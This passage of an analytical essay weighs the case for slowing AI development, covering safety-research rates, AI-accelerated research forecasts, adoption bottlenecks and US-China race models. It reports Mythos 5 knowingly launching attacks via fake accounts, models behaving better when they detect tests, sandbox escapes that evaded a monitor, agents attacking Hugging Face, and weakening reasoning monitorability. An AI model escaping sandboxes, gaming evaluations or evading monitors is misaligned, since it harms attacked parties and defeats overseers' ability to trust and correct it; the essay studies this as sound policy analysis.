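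XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic had already disagreed in October about whether newer models behaved better because of training or because they detected that they were being tested. According to the same article, both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested.

Meanwhile, one of the main safety methods was getting weaker. Companies commonly use one AI model to monitor another by reading its actions and the reasoning it writes out before acting. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties this method depends on are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, add that some of these properties are weakening faster than AISI expected.

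The Chinese news site iFeng reports some of the results. Without writing out its working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models managed only problems that would take about six minutes. AISI also asked models to break out of simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of runs. When it did try, it escaped unnoticed 45% of the time, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. AISI tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off. The monitor still caught nearly every escape that required the most complicated steps.

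In Gan's terms, this is safety knowledge going out of date. If half of it were lost over the period, research would have to be more productive than he assumes for his plan of learning first to keep both promises. Earlier in the year, Taylor wrote in a personal capacity that present oversight was "pretty decent", but that people might be "playing on easy-mode today".

### Whether capability brings safety with it

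Some accelerationists expect AI to become safer as it becomes more capable, in which case slowing capability would also slow safety. Richard Ren and colleagues gathered early evidence on this in *Safetywashing* (2024). They used standard tests to score the general capability of dozens of language models, and found that results on many safety tests closely followed those scores. They warned that companies could therefore present ordinary progress as progress in safety. An optimist could take the same finding as good news, because it suggests that a more capable model will do better on those tests without special effort. Other safety tests showed the opposite pattern, with more capable models knowing more that could help someone make a weapon.

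AI models mostly answered questions in 2024 and act for hours on their own in 2026, and the link between capability and safety is still mixed. A more capable model understands better what people want from it. It can also solve harder problems without writing down its reasoning, tell more easily that someone is testing it, and cooperate with other agents to cheat. Mythos 5 understood that its attacks would hurt people and carried them out anyway. Mythos 5.2 is more capable and behaves better, but Anthropic spent the months in between working on these faults, so greater capability doesn't explain all of the improvement.

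Capability progress may still help safety indirectly, by giving researchers better models to study and AI assistants to do the work. Gan's scenario allows for some of this by assuming that half of what a lab normally learns about safety needs no dedicated compute, because it comes from things like observing the models that customers use. But AI assistants also speed up capability research, and a company in a race has more reason to use them for that. Whether safety gains keep up would then depend partly on how companies choose to divide their compute.

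### What researchers would have to measure

Gan's thresholds show how precise the evidence would need to be. At his assumed productivity, a month of research with the usual effort removes 8.3% of the hazard. At 0.69 times that productivity it removes 5.8%, and at 0.57 times it removes 4.8%. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of test runs and researchers work on it for six months. The rate falls to about 6.0% if they remove 8.3% a month, and to 7.4% if they remove 4.8%. AISI's 43 runs are too few to distinguish these two rates, but a few thousand automated runs would probably be enough.

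For that to be a fair measurement, a company would have to keep the model's capability fixed during the research, and outsiders would have to test it in situations the researchers had not seen. Researchers could then apply the same methods to the next, stronger model and record how much of the improvement remained. Repeating this over several generations, starting with old models that companies already have, would show whether early findings still apply to later models and whether better models make research more productive. These two things determine when a pause is most valuable.

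Testers would also need to check whether the model behaves well only because it suspects a test. They could run the same scenario many times, vary how much it looks like a test, and see whether the model's behaviour changes. If it doesn't, the fall from 39% to 3.1% is strong evidence for the optimists, but if misbehaviour rises again as the scenario becomes more realistic, the fall is weak evidence of what the model would do outside a test.

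None of these experiments measures the chance of losing control of AI, so researchers would have to check test results against what happens in real use. After the July incidents, METR called on companies to log such cases systematically and to allow deeper investigations of the worst, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Companies would also need to record how often models had the chance to do serious harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a search of about 481 million transcripts found only four serious incidents. That rate probably isn't comparable to AISI's nine in 43, because most of the transcripts likely gave the model no real target to attack. The count also depends on how broad the search is, since an earlier, narrower one missed one of the four. If companies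 published both the number of chances and how often models took them, outsiders could see whether the models that do best in tests also cause the fewest incidents.

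## Whether AI or institutions will set the pace of change

Gan took his 18-month timetable from the AI Futures Project, which now expects AI to take over AI research during 2027. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's large economic and social effects to take decades, however capable the models become, because people and organizations change slowly. Governments may have about a year to prepare if the AI Futures Project is right, but if Narayanan and Kapoor are, governments have time to adapt and the speed of AI companies matters much less.

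### Invention, application and adoption

*AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, compares AI to electricity and the internet, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. In it, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish the invention of new methods, such as large language models, from innovation, which turns those methods into products. Adoption happens when people and businesses decide to use the products, and diffusion is the spread of that use through the whole economy. In an example from a review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, building a better language model is invention, using it in a new legal research tool is innovation, and persuading large numbers of law firms to adopt the tool is diffusion.

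Each stage has its own speed limit. A researcher can test an idea in days, but a law firm has to find out whether a tool is reliable, retrain its staff and perhaps change how it charges clients. In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan compares this to the electrification of factories. Owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with a big electric motor. The large gains came decades later, after they rearranged their factories around many small motors.

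Narayanan also thinks slow adoption holds back the technology itself. Developers have taken most of what they can from the internet, so AI now has to learn by doing, which it can do only where people use it. Self-driving cars took decades partly for this reason.

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, November 2026) announced a research organization based on this view. It also sorted other people's views on a chart by how seriously they take AI's potential and how seriously they take the bottlenecks between a capable model and its effects. Many AI executives take the potential seriously and ignore the bottlenecks. So do some of the industry's fiercest critics, who expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle and so focus on slowing it down. Other people see the bottlenecks clearly but treat existing professions and rules as fixed. Kapoor and his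 co-authors want more people to take both the potential and the bottlenecks seriously.

Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. Enthusiasts expect AI to cure nearly all diseases quickly, and doubters reply that clinical trials take years no matter how the drug is found. Suppose, with invented numbers, that finding a drug takes four years and testing it takes eight. AI that finds drugs four times as fast would cut the total from twelve years to nine. Regulators who halved the testing time would cut it to eight without better AI, and both improvements together would cut it to five. Kapoor and colleagues complain that the debate usually ends before anyone asks how to make the trials faster.

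### How much AI speeds up AI research

The best evidence for the fast forecast comes from METR's study of Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small team spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models roughly twice as fast as before, and tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the acceleration.

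The estimate is uncertain. It ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 when the team included other companies' models. Much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the investigators had found most informative because, Anthropic said, it could help other developers speed up. Even people who saw that evidence could plausibly interpret much of it in several ways.

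In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this study, explains why she thinks a doubling is more dramatic than it sounds. Models improve because developers train them with more compute and because researchers find better methods. Suppose each normally contributes one unit of progress a year. To double the total from two units to four while compute still contributes one, better methods must contribute three. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, tripling the rate of discovery with the same compute takes nine times as much labour. Cotra's own range is four to nine times, but she raises her best guess to about ten because researchers who work faster also use up the easy ideas faster. Anthropic's staff put their own speed-up at about twelve times.

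Self-reports like theirs can mislead. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much more value they created with AI, rather than how much faster they worked, because the two can differ. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but might never have thought the dashboard worth building without AI. Counting code has a similar problem. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) estimates that coding agents had at least doubled what each researcher achieved, provided a line of code is worth as much as before, though others at METR disagree with him.

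Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that METR attributes too much of the acceleration to AI. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute, but a company whose researchers work faster also has reason to give them more compute for experiments. His formula makes software progress proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, so doubling labour alone speeds up progress by 46%, while doubling both inputs doubles its pace. Once he allows for the extra compute, AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration. He sees this as a reason for governments to limit research compute, as Lifland would like.

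Other measurements also suggest faster progress. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability, mostly due to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, had been rising by about 14 points a year. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, five points above the previous one, and *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that this beat the earlier trend. METR relied on Anthropic's internal version of the index, which includes unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at public models could still see a single jump followed by the old rate of progress.

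The companies' own statements are more cautious than the forecasts based on their data. In a document for investors, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatically accelerated progress, and it has since announced that it meets that threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that models from July had already crossed an early-warning threshold, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. OpenAI wrote in September that fully autonomous self-improvement was not happening and that nobody should pursue it until it was safe.

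Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, notes that Anthropic commissioned METR's study and was about to sell shares, hoping for a valuation of $1.4 trillion. Such a company might want investors to hear that its AI is improving itself. But the same news invites regulation, so it is hard to say which way Anthropic's interests would bias the result.

### From a doubling to a date

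Five days after METR's study, the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI by itself was speeding up progress to 1.7 times what it would have been without it. They count AI as a superhuman researcher once a company would rather have only automated researchers than the world's best human team working without AI. All of them expect this in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

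They used several methods to date the superhuman researcher:

| Method | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for how much research it has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speed-up per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
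| Keep only the runs of their older model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November | February 2027 |

The methods agree fairly well, but most use METR's estimate or figures from Anthropic's staff, so a mistake in those would affect nearly every row. Three methods also assume that a recent trend will continue linearly or exponentially, without modelling what might change it.

The group's forecasts have also changed a good deal. When Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) published *AI 2027*, they considered 2027 the most likely year for AI to match people at most work, though their median dates were later. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measured progress was about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later revised to 75%. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for fully automated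 coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) changed their dates only slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. At that time, Kokotajlo's version of the model gave less than a 4% chance to a speed-up as large as the one they now infer for November. Forecasters should change their minds when surprised, but a method that gave such low odds to what they inferred three months later could be wrong again, in either direction.

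Lambert (2026) takes a position between the two forecasts in *Lossy self-improvement*. He expects a year or more of rapid progress as AI makes research easier, but thinks self-improvement loses too much to cause a sudden takeoff.

Narayanan had objected in September to similar extrapolations from Anthropic's automation figures. He argued that handing tasks to AI is not the same as automating them, and that automating every task would still not automate the process of research. People can give AI a job once they understand it well enough to write it down as a task, but he expects them to remain the bottleneck in the work between tasks, such as deciding what is worth doing. He also worries that if every researcher relies on similar models, their ideas will become alike, so the field could learn less even as each person produces more.

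Kapoor and colleagues tested part of this claim earlier in 2026 by asking AI agents to carry out open-ended research. Expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers, and the group plans to repeat the test with better models. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November shows how far AI has come on the hardest problems, but mathematicians can check a proof. Someone directing AI research has to judge which of many plausible projects deserves a month of scarce compute, and often can't tell even afterwards whether the choice was right.

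### What has changed outside the AI companies

Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. In early 2026 it was growing at an annual rate of eightfold. Customers do not usually increase their spending that much on something they have barely begun to use. But revenue can grow very fast from a small base and still be a small part of the economy.

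When Narayanan prepared his World Bank slides, about 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. He took this use to raise labour productivity by 0.125–0.875 percentage points, which is consistent with AI making each of those hours about 25% more productive. These figures are old and today's are surely higher, but they still show why counting users can mislead. A person who asks a chatbot one question a week counts as much as one who uses it all day.

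Software companies have gone furthest in adopting AI. Narayanan says that a year ago, many people expected software output to explode and engineers to lose their jobs once AI wrote nearly all the code. AI now writes nearly all the code for many teams, but they release software only moderately faster and still need engineers. It is unclear how much their users have gained. Other professions may follow the same course, though their work is often harder to check than code and the adjustment could take longer.

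Both sides can cite US employment data. The journalist Derek Thompson observed earlier in 2026 that growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in some jobs that looked vulnerable to AI. Unemployment was 4.0% in November, although payrolls fell by 6,000, HRD America reported. A study by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which Axios covered that month, found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend would predict, mostly because employers had held back on hiring. AI is a possible cause, according to the study. But white-collar employment began falling in April 2023, when few employers were making much use of language models, so AI is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

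### Why faster progress does not settle the matter

METR measured invention, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor's claim is mainly about adoption and diffusion. They wrote in 2025 that their argument would hold even if AI began improving itself. An AI that could design a better model would still need a hospital's permission to treat patients. Kokotajlo's forecasting record gives them some support. According to *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, his 2021 essay about the next five years was eerily accurate about the technology but mostly wrong about its social effects, as he later conceded.

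The same reasoning can make the thesis too hard to disprove. If rapid progress in the laboratory never counts against it, and any delay outside counts in its favour, it starts to look like a truism, and Narayanan and Kapoor admit that many readers find it almost tautological. It is a real prediction only where a sufficiently capable AI might remove a bottleneck by itself. An AI that could simulate the human body well enough to replace most clinical trials would remove one, at least if regulators accepted the simulations. So would AI workers that a new company could use from its first day, without reorganizing existing staff. Such companies might take most of the customers of established firms within a few years, even if those firms needed decades to adapt.

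Unlike most organizations, AI companies build the tools they use, face few outside rules on their research, and can change a process in an afternoon. Their fast adoption of AI is therefore weak evidence that hospitals and schools will adopt it quickly. But if the AI Futures Project is right about the danger, the pace in hospitals and schools may not matter much, because a misaligned model could cause a disaster from inside the company that built it. An unreleased prototype was behind much of the Hugging Face attack. Narayanan and Kapoor's rule that risks arise when people deploy AI can cover that attack only if using a model internally counts as deployment.

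### Resilience or a slowdown

Lifland and colleagues think the new forecast makes it urgent to pause AI development or at least slow it substantially. They think companies are not on track to align a superhuman researcher, and that if one appears soon, China will probably be able to steal the method for training it. On this view, most of the useful time for safety work comes before 2028, and a delay of a few months could matter a lot.

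Narayanan and Kapoor would rather invest in resilience, a society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They do not rely on slow adoption to protect people from criminals and terrorists because, as they point out in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, an attacker can misuse a model immediately, without reorganizing a company. They want experts to use AI to look for weaknesses in schools, hospitals and power grids as well as in technology companies. Against biological attacks, they propose better screening of orders for synthetic DNA and closer tracking of dangerous materials, which also help against attackers who don't use AI.

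Their objection to restricting models is partly practical. Nuclear controls work to some extent because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain, but rivals can match a leading AI model within months. To stop dangerous abilities from spreading, a government would have to restrict openly available models, then perhaps access to commercial ones and the movement of researchers. They recall that the US government once tried to limit encryption software because criminals might use it, but later gave way, and encryption became the basis of online banking. They also note that programs far better than people at finding software flaws have been freely available for years, and that defenders have benefited from them.

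They accept that some restrictions could give defenders a little time, and consider chip export controls a modest step. But they want stronger justification for rules that act on predicted harm, burden people who did not cause it, or bypass normal lawmaking. A mandatory pause would probably do the first two.

Resilience, however, depends on the same slow institutions. If a hospital takes years to adopt an AI system that would help its patients, it may take just as long to adopt one that protects its computers, while attackers can use AI without waiting for approval. The thousands of unrepaired flaws in Anthropic's public ledger suggest that this is already happening. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that the US government has done little so far and is bad at coordinating many agencies and industries. They reply that a restriction lasting only months cannot replace that work. But extra months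 would help slow defenders more than fast ones, so their account of bottlenecks also gives some support to pacing.

It also weakens part of the accelerationist case. In Bostrom's model, delaying superintelligence by a year delays its cures by a year. But a drug that would spend that year waiting for a clinical trial anyway would arrive no later. If trials are the bottleneck, slowing AI companies causes fewer deaths than Bostrom's model implies, and people who want cures soon would do better to campaign for faster trials than for faster AI development.

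Narayanan does favour one limit on AI development, a restriction on fully automated self-improvement. He thinks people can keep control of AI as long as they remain involved at enough points in the research, but that they could lose it if self-improvement is fully automated. He calls such automation a more important and workable target for regulation than compute or superintelligence. Amodei's proposed waiting period targets the same process, so a person could support some version of it whichever forecast they accept.

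### What would count against each forecast by the end of 2028

The fast forecast can be tested on 1 January 2028, but the arrival of AI better than top experts by then would be much stronger evidence for it than the absence of such AI would be against it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that someone who believes the fast forecast puts the chance of such AI by that date at 50%, and someone who believes the slow one puts it at 2%. An undecided observer should then multiply the odds in favour of the fast forecast by 25 if such AI arrives, but only roughly halve them if it does not. A second year without it would count for more. The fast forecast would also lose support if METR repeated its study and found that progress had settled at twice the old pace, or had slowed while staff kept reporting ever larger speed-ups.

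Narayanan has predicted that there will be no sudden jump when AI can do every task in most office jobs, including research. He would be wrong about research if a company handed all its research tasks to AI and then made several years' progress in a few months. But evidence that institutions had stopped mattering would have to come from ordinary workplaces, for instance several years' productivity growth in one year, or a sharp fall in employment across many professions at firms that had not reorganized. Much shorter drug development without any reform of clinical trials would be especially strong evidence, because Kapoor and colleagues chose that example themselves.

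A deliberate slowdown would make some of these tests harder to interpret. Lifland and colleagues assumed in their forecast that no substantial slowdown would happen, and Anthropic has slowed down a little since then. If companies slow down further and 2028 passes without dramatic change, people who believed the fast forecast can credit the slowdown, while those who believed the slow one can say it was never needed. Researchers could still learn something by measuring, as METR did, how much AI adds to the progress that companies continue to make.

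## Whether rivals can be slowed too

Anthropic has slowed down a little, but a company or country that slows down alone may only let a less careful rival take the lead. President Trump made this argument against Amodei's September proposal when he said that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to a TechRadar article also called *Pacing the Frontier*. Many people who fear AI accept part of the argument. Anthropic made its own possible pause conditional on laboratories in several countries stopping together, according to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai.

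### From a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, use a payoff table to show why the argument is persuasive and where they think it fails. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as able as the best humans in every kind of mental work. In each cell below, the first number is the outcome's value to the United States and the second is its value to China.

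| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **United States races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If China holds back, the United States gets a payoff of 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better for the United States in both cases, and China is in the same position. So both race and get 2, although each would get 3 if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

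Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then change the payoffs in three steps. They warn that only the ranking of the numbers matters, not their exact size.

| View of the race | Both hold back | Race alone | Hold back alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters of racing are right | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| A race also makes catastrophe more likely for both | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| The winner may be unable to dominate the loser | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
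| Cooperation brings benefits of its own | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

Making the race more dangerous does not stop it, because a country still does better by racing, whether its rival holds back (4 rather than 3) or races (1 rather than 0). If holding back together becomes worth more than racing alone, as in the bottom row, a country that expects its rival to hold back will want to do the same. This is called a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all cooperate, but who will each chase a hare if they expect the others to leave.

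A race can still happen in a stag hunt, because a country that expects its rival to race does better by racing too. With the numbers in the bottom row, holding back is the better choice if the chance that the rival will also hold back is more than one in three. If mutual restraint were worth 3.5 instead of 5, that chance would have to be more than two in three. So even leaders who agree that a race is dangerous need some reason to trust each other.

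The two countries would not need to trust each other if a race were worse than letting the rival win. If both racing were worth −1 and the other numbers in the bottom row stayed the same, each country would hold back whatever the other did. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention that extinction may be much worse than domination by a rival, but leave this out of their tables.

### Why racing might not serve a country's own interests

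Supporters of racing usually assume that the first country to control AGI will gain a "decisive strategic advantage", enough power to dominate everyone else. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a small lead would be enough. On an imaginary scale of capability, a country at level 30 might overwhelm one at level 15 but not one at level 29. A large lead is also hard to keep, because rivals can steal a model, copy its abilities or sabotage the data centres where it runs. In 2025, AI companies' security was generally thought to be at level two or three on a five-level scale, where the top level can stop the most determined government hackers.

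A country whose AI improves itself might gain a large lead before rivals could react. But self-improvement would also make loss of control more likely, and the country would gain nothing from its lead if it lost control of the AI.

Alignment would solve only some of the problems. A government could misuse an obedient AI, or attack a rival to stop it from getting one. If AI seemed able to find nuclear submarines and mobile missiles, a nuclear power might fear losing its ability to retaliate and put its weapons on higher alert, even if the fear was mistaken. Racing also makes safety research less useful, since a test that reveals a dangerous model helps only if the developer can stop without falling too far behind its rivals.

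Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so both sides could enter a crisis expecting to win. They see reasons to doubt that either country would start a preventive war, since leaders tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and both countries have nuclear weapons. But leaders might take the risk if they saw a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. A race would also increase tension over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

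Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, an American attempt to win such a race could provoke China into joining it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if it is certain that its rival will race regardless. In their paper, they argue that nobody can be certain of this and that each country's behaviour influences the other's. That seems right, but many supporters of racing believe they are close enough to certain, and if they are, the paper gives them little reason to change course.

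### Racing now to be careful later

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the best reply in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expects superintelligence to give its owner a military advantage comparable only to that of nuclear weapons, and fears that authoritarian governments would use it for conquest. He also thinks the danger of an accident is greatest in a close race, when each side abandons caution for fear of the other. A country can pause for a year and keep its lead if it is two years ahead, but not if it is two months ahead. So someone very worried about losing control of AI might still want to race now, to have time for safety later.

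The payoff tables cannot represent this argument because each country in them chooses only once. Still, the plan works only if the rival does not speed up in response and the leader stops once it is far enough ahead. Aschenbrenner himself thought China could become competitive unless American laboratories greatly improved their security.

Anthropic would rather widen the lead by slowing China. Chhabra (2025), testifying for the company, told US senators that, of the factors they could control, access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools mattered most to whether China closed the gap. Amodei rejects a pause partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But he asks how a slightly better model would turn into military dominance when factories, energy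 and alliances matter too. If AI became powerful enough to make those irrelevant, he sees no reason to assume the United States would still control it.

### A model in which the leader waits

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, model two rival companies that care only about profit and can change speed at any time. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China. Each company chooses a speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (a race). A safety threshold, the level of capability that people can handle safely, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1.

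There is no risk while the more advanced company is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can happen at any moment, and being further above never makes one less likely. A disaster permanently ends both companies' profits. Until then, a company with capability A, facing a rival with capability B, earns profits at the rate

e^(αA − βB)

where α is larger than β and both are positive. A company therefore gains from its own progress and loses from its rival's, but both gain if they advance together.

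Fudenberg and Koh compare constant racing with a strategy they call pacing:

- A company that is behind races until it catches up.
- The leader may race to a chosen distance above the threshold, then stops until its rival or the threshold catches up. At the threshold, it advances only as fast as safety does.
- When the companies are level at the threshold, both keep to the speed of safety. If they are a little above it, both pause, but if they are far above it, both race.

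Only the most advanced system creates risk, so the follower can race without adding to the danger. Restraint by the leader lets the follower catch up, which means a narrowing gap does not prove that restraint has failed.

A strategy is stable if neither company can gain by abandoning it alone. Suppose the risk of disaster is the same everywhere above the threshold, at λ per unit of time. Which strategies are stable then depends on how λ compares with two numbers:

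| Risk above the threshold | Stable strategies |
|---|---|
| λ below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing only |
| λ between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α | Both racing and pacing |
| λ above (1 − g)α | Pacing only |

Racing is faster than pacing by 1 − g. If both companies race, each one's profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β), so both are better off racing if the risk is smaller than that. A company that slows down while its rival races gives up more profit growth, (1 − g)α, because it loses the benefit of its own extra progress and is still hurt by its rival's. If the risk is between these two amounts, each company would prefer that both pace, but neither can bring that about alone.

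Fudenberg and Koh give an example in this middle range, with α = 2, β = 1 and g = ½. A company with a small lead reaches the threshold and has to decide whether to slow down. Racing is worth 0.345 to it, in units based on its current profits. Slowing down is worth 0.340 if the rival catches up and the race then resumes. If the rival catches up and then slows down too, the same formulas give about 0.370. The leader therefore risks losing about 0.005 for a possible gain of about 0.025, so slowing down is worth trying if the chance that the rival will follow is more than about one in six. But if the leader is sure that its rival will always race, it races too, even though both end up worse off than if both had slowed down.

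Companies in this model can still show restraint when rivalry is fiercer. If β rises to 1.8, each company loses nearly as much from its rival's progress as it gains from its own, so both gain very little by racing. The range in which both strategies are stable then grows from 0.5–1 to 0.1–1. Faster safety progress and more patient companies also favour pacing. If AI is already far above the threshold, however, the leader keeps racing because it would lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up, which is a reason to start pacing early.

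Secrecy makes pacing harder. Suppose one company secretly races for six months before its rival notices. With g = ½, the first company gains a lead worth three months of full-speed progress, and keeps it even if the rival then races too. In the middle range, pacing is stable only if companies can see each other's progress soon enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators such as METR could report on models before release, which would shorten the delay before a rival notices.

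In some ways, pacing is easier in the model than in the real world. Everyone in the model knows where the safety threshold is, and no lead lets one side dominate the other permanently, as Aschenbrenner fears one could. In another way pacing is harder in the model, because the companies count only their lost profits when a disaster strikes. Governments would presumably also care about their citizens, which should make them more willing to wait.

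### How far behind China is

Most estimates put the American lead at months rather than years. Scher and colleagues estimated it at about six months, and Lifland considers it "nowhere near" long enough for the slowdown he wants.

A country that leads in AI can delay its own progress only by the length of its lead before a rival catches up. If the United States is six months ahead and pauses, China catches up in six months. If the United States continues at half speed, China needs a year, but American companies make six months' worth of progress in that year, so the delay is still six months. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two. With a six-month lead, the United States could not take that much time and stay ahead unless China slowed down too, either because of an agreement or a shortage of chips.

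The gap in computing power looks much larger. Anthropic argued in 2026 that democracies have a substantial lead in compute and shouldn't give it away. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) estimates that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia. The estimate compares only two sites, so it doesn't measure the gap between China's total computing power and America's.

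Chinese companies have less compute, but they may stay close partly through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of doing this on an "industrial scale", The Next Web reported. According to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. An American official told Reuters that the US government considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with the Chinese companies called it one reason among several.

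This dispute matters for decisions about how fast to develop AI, as well as for trade. A company that relies on copying can catch up with the leader but can't easily overtake it, and slower American progress would leave it less to copy. If the American official is right, the United States could slow down at less risk to its lead than the usual argument assumes. If Chinese companies depend mainly on their own research, it would be much riskier for the United States to slow down alone. Researchers could learn more about which is true by watching how fast Chinese models improve when American companies restrict access or delay releases, as Anthropic is doing now.

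### Talks between the United States and China

In May 2026 the US and Chinese governments agreed at a summit in Beijing to hold new talks on AI safety. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials saw the talks as a way to learn about China's progress and weaknesses. That gives even a suspicious government a reason to attend. In September the two sides also discussed AI during trade consultations, which China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described as candid and constructive.

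Presidents Trump and Xi then met in Washington. Their summit ended without a formal agreement on AI, according to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), though American officials had announced plans for an incident line beforehand. On 25 September, the White House confirmed the line and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The name is misleading because the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for all AI. China's announcement, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), called it an AI dialogue about risks and benefits.

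An incident line between the United States and China could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, but it would not limit what either country builds. If a swarm of American agents escaped and attacked Chinese computers, as OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Chinese leaders would need to know quickly that nobody had ordered the attack.

The presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, but the reported agreements did not include one to slow AI development. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and China said in its account that AI should always remain under human control. Voice of America reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described an agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions, which neither side mentioned in its written statements.

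China had reacted angrily to Amodei's September essay, which said a Chinese lead in AI would gravely endanger the United States and the world. TechRadar reported that Beijing called the demands for a slowdown "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook". Two weeks later, China described the new dialogue as an "important pathway", according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). This suggests Chinese leaders are willing to discuss AI risks but object to a plan that would keep their country behind.

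Amodei welcomes the incident line and wants to coordinate with China on safety, while keeping the export controls that limit China's access to chips. If holding back under this plan means staying in second place permanently, China may value mutual restraint at less than the 5 in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's final table. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, the leader waits and the follower is free to catch up. American leaders might find that just as hard to accept, since few would agree to let China catch up. A workable deal probably has to leave China better off than it would be in a race while leaving the United States secure. Plan A tries to do this by raising a shared ceiling on AI capabilities.

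### Antitrust law

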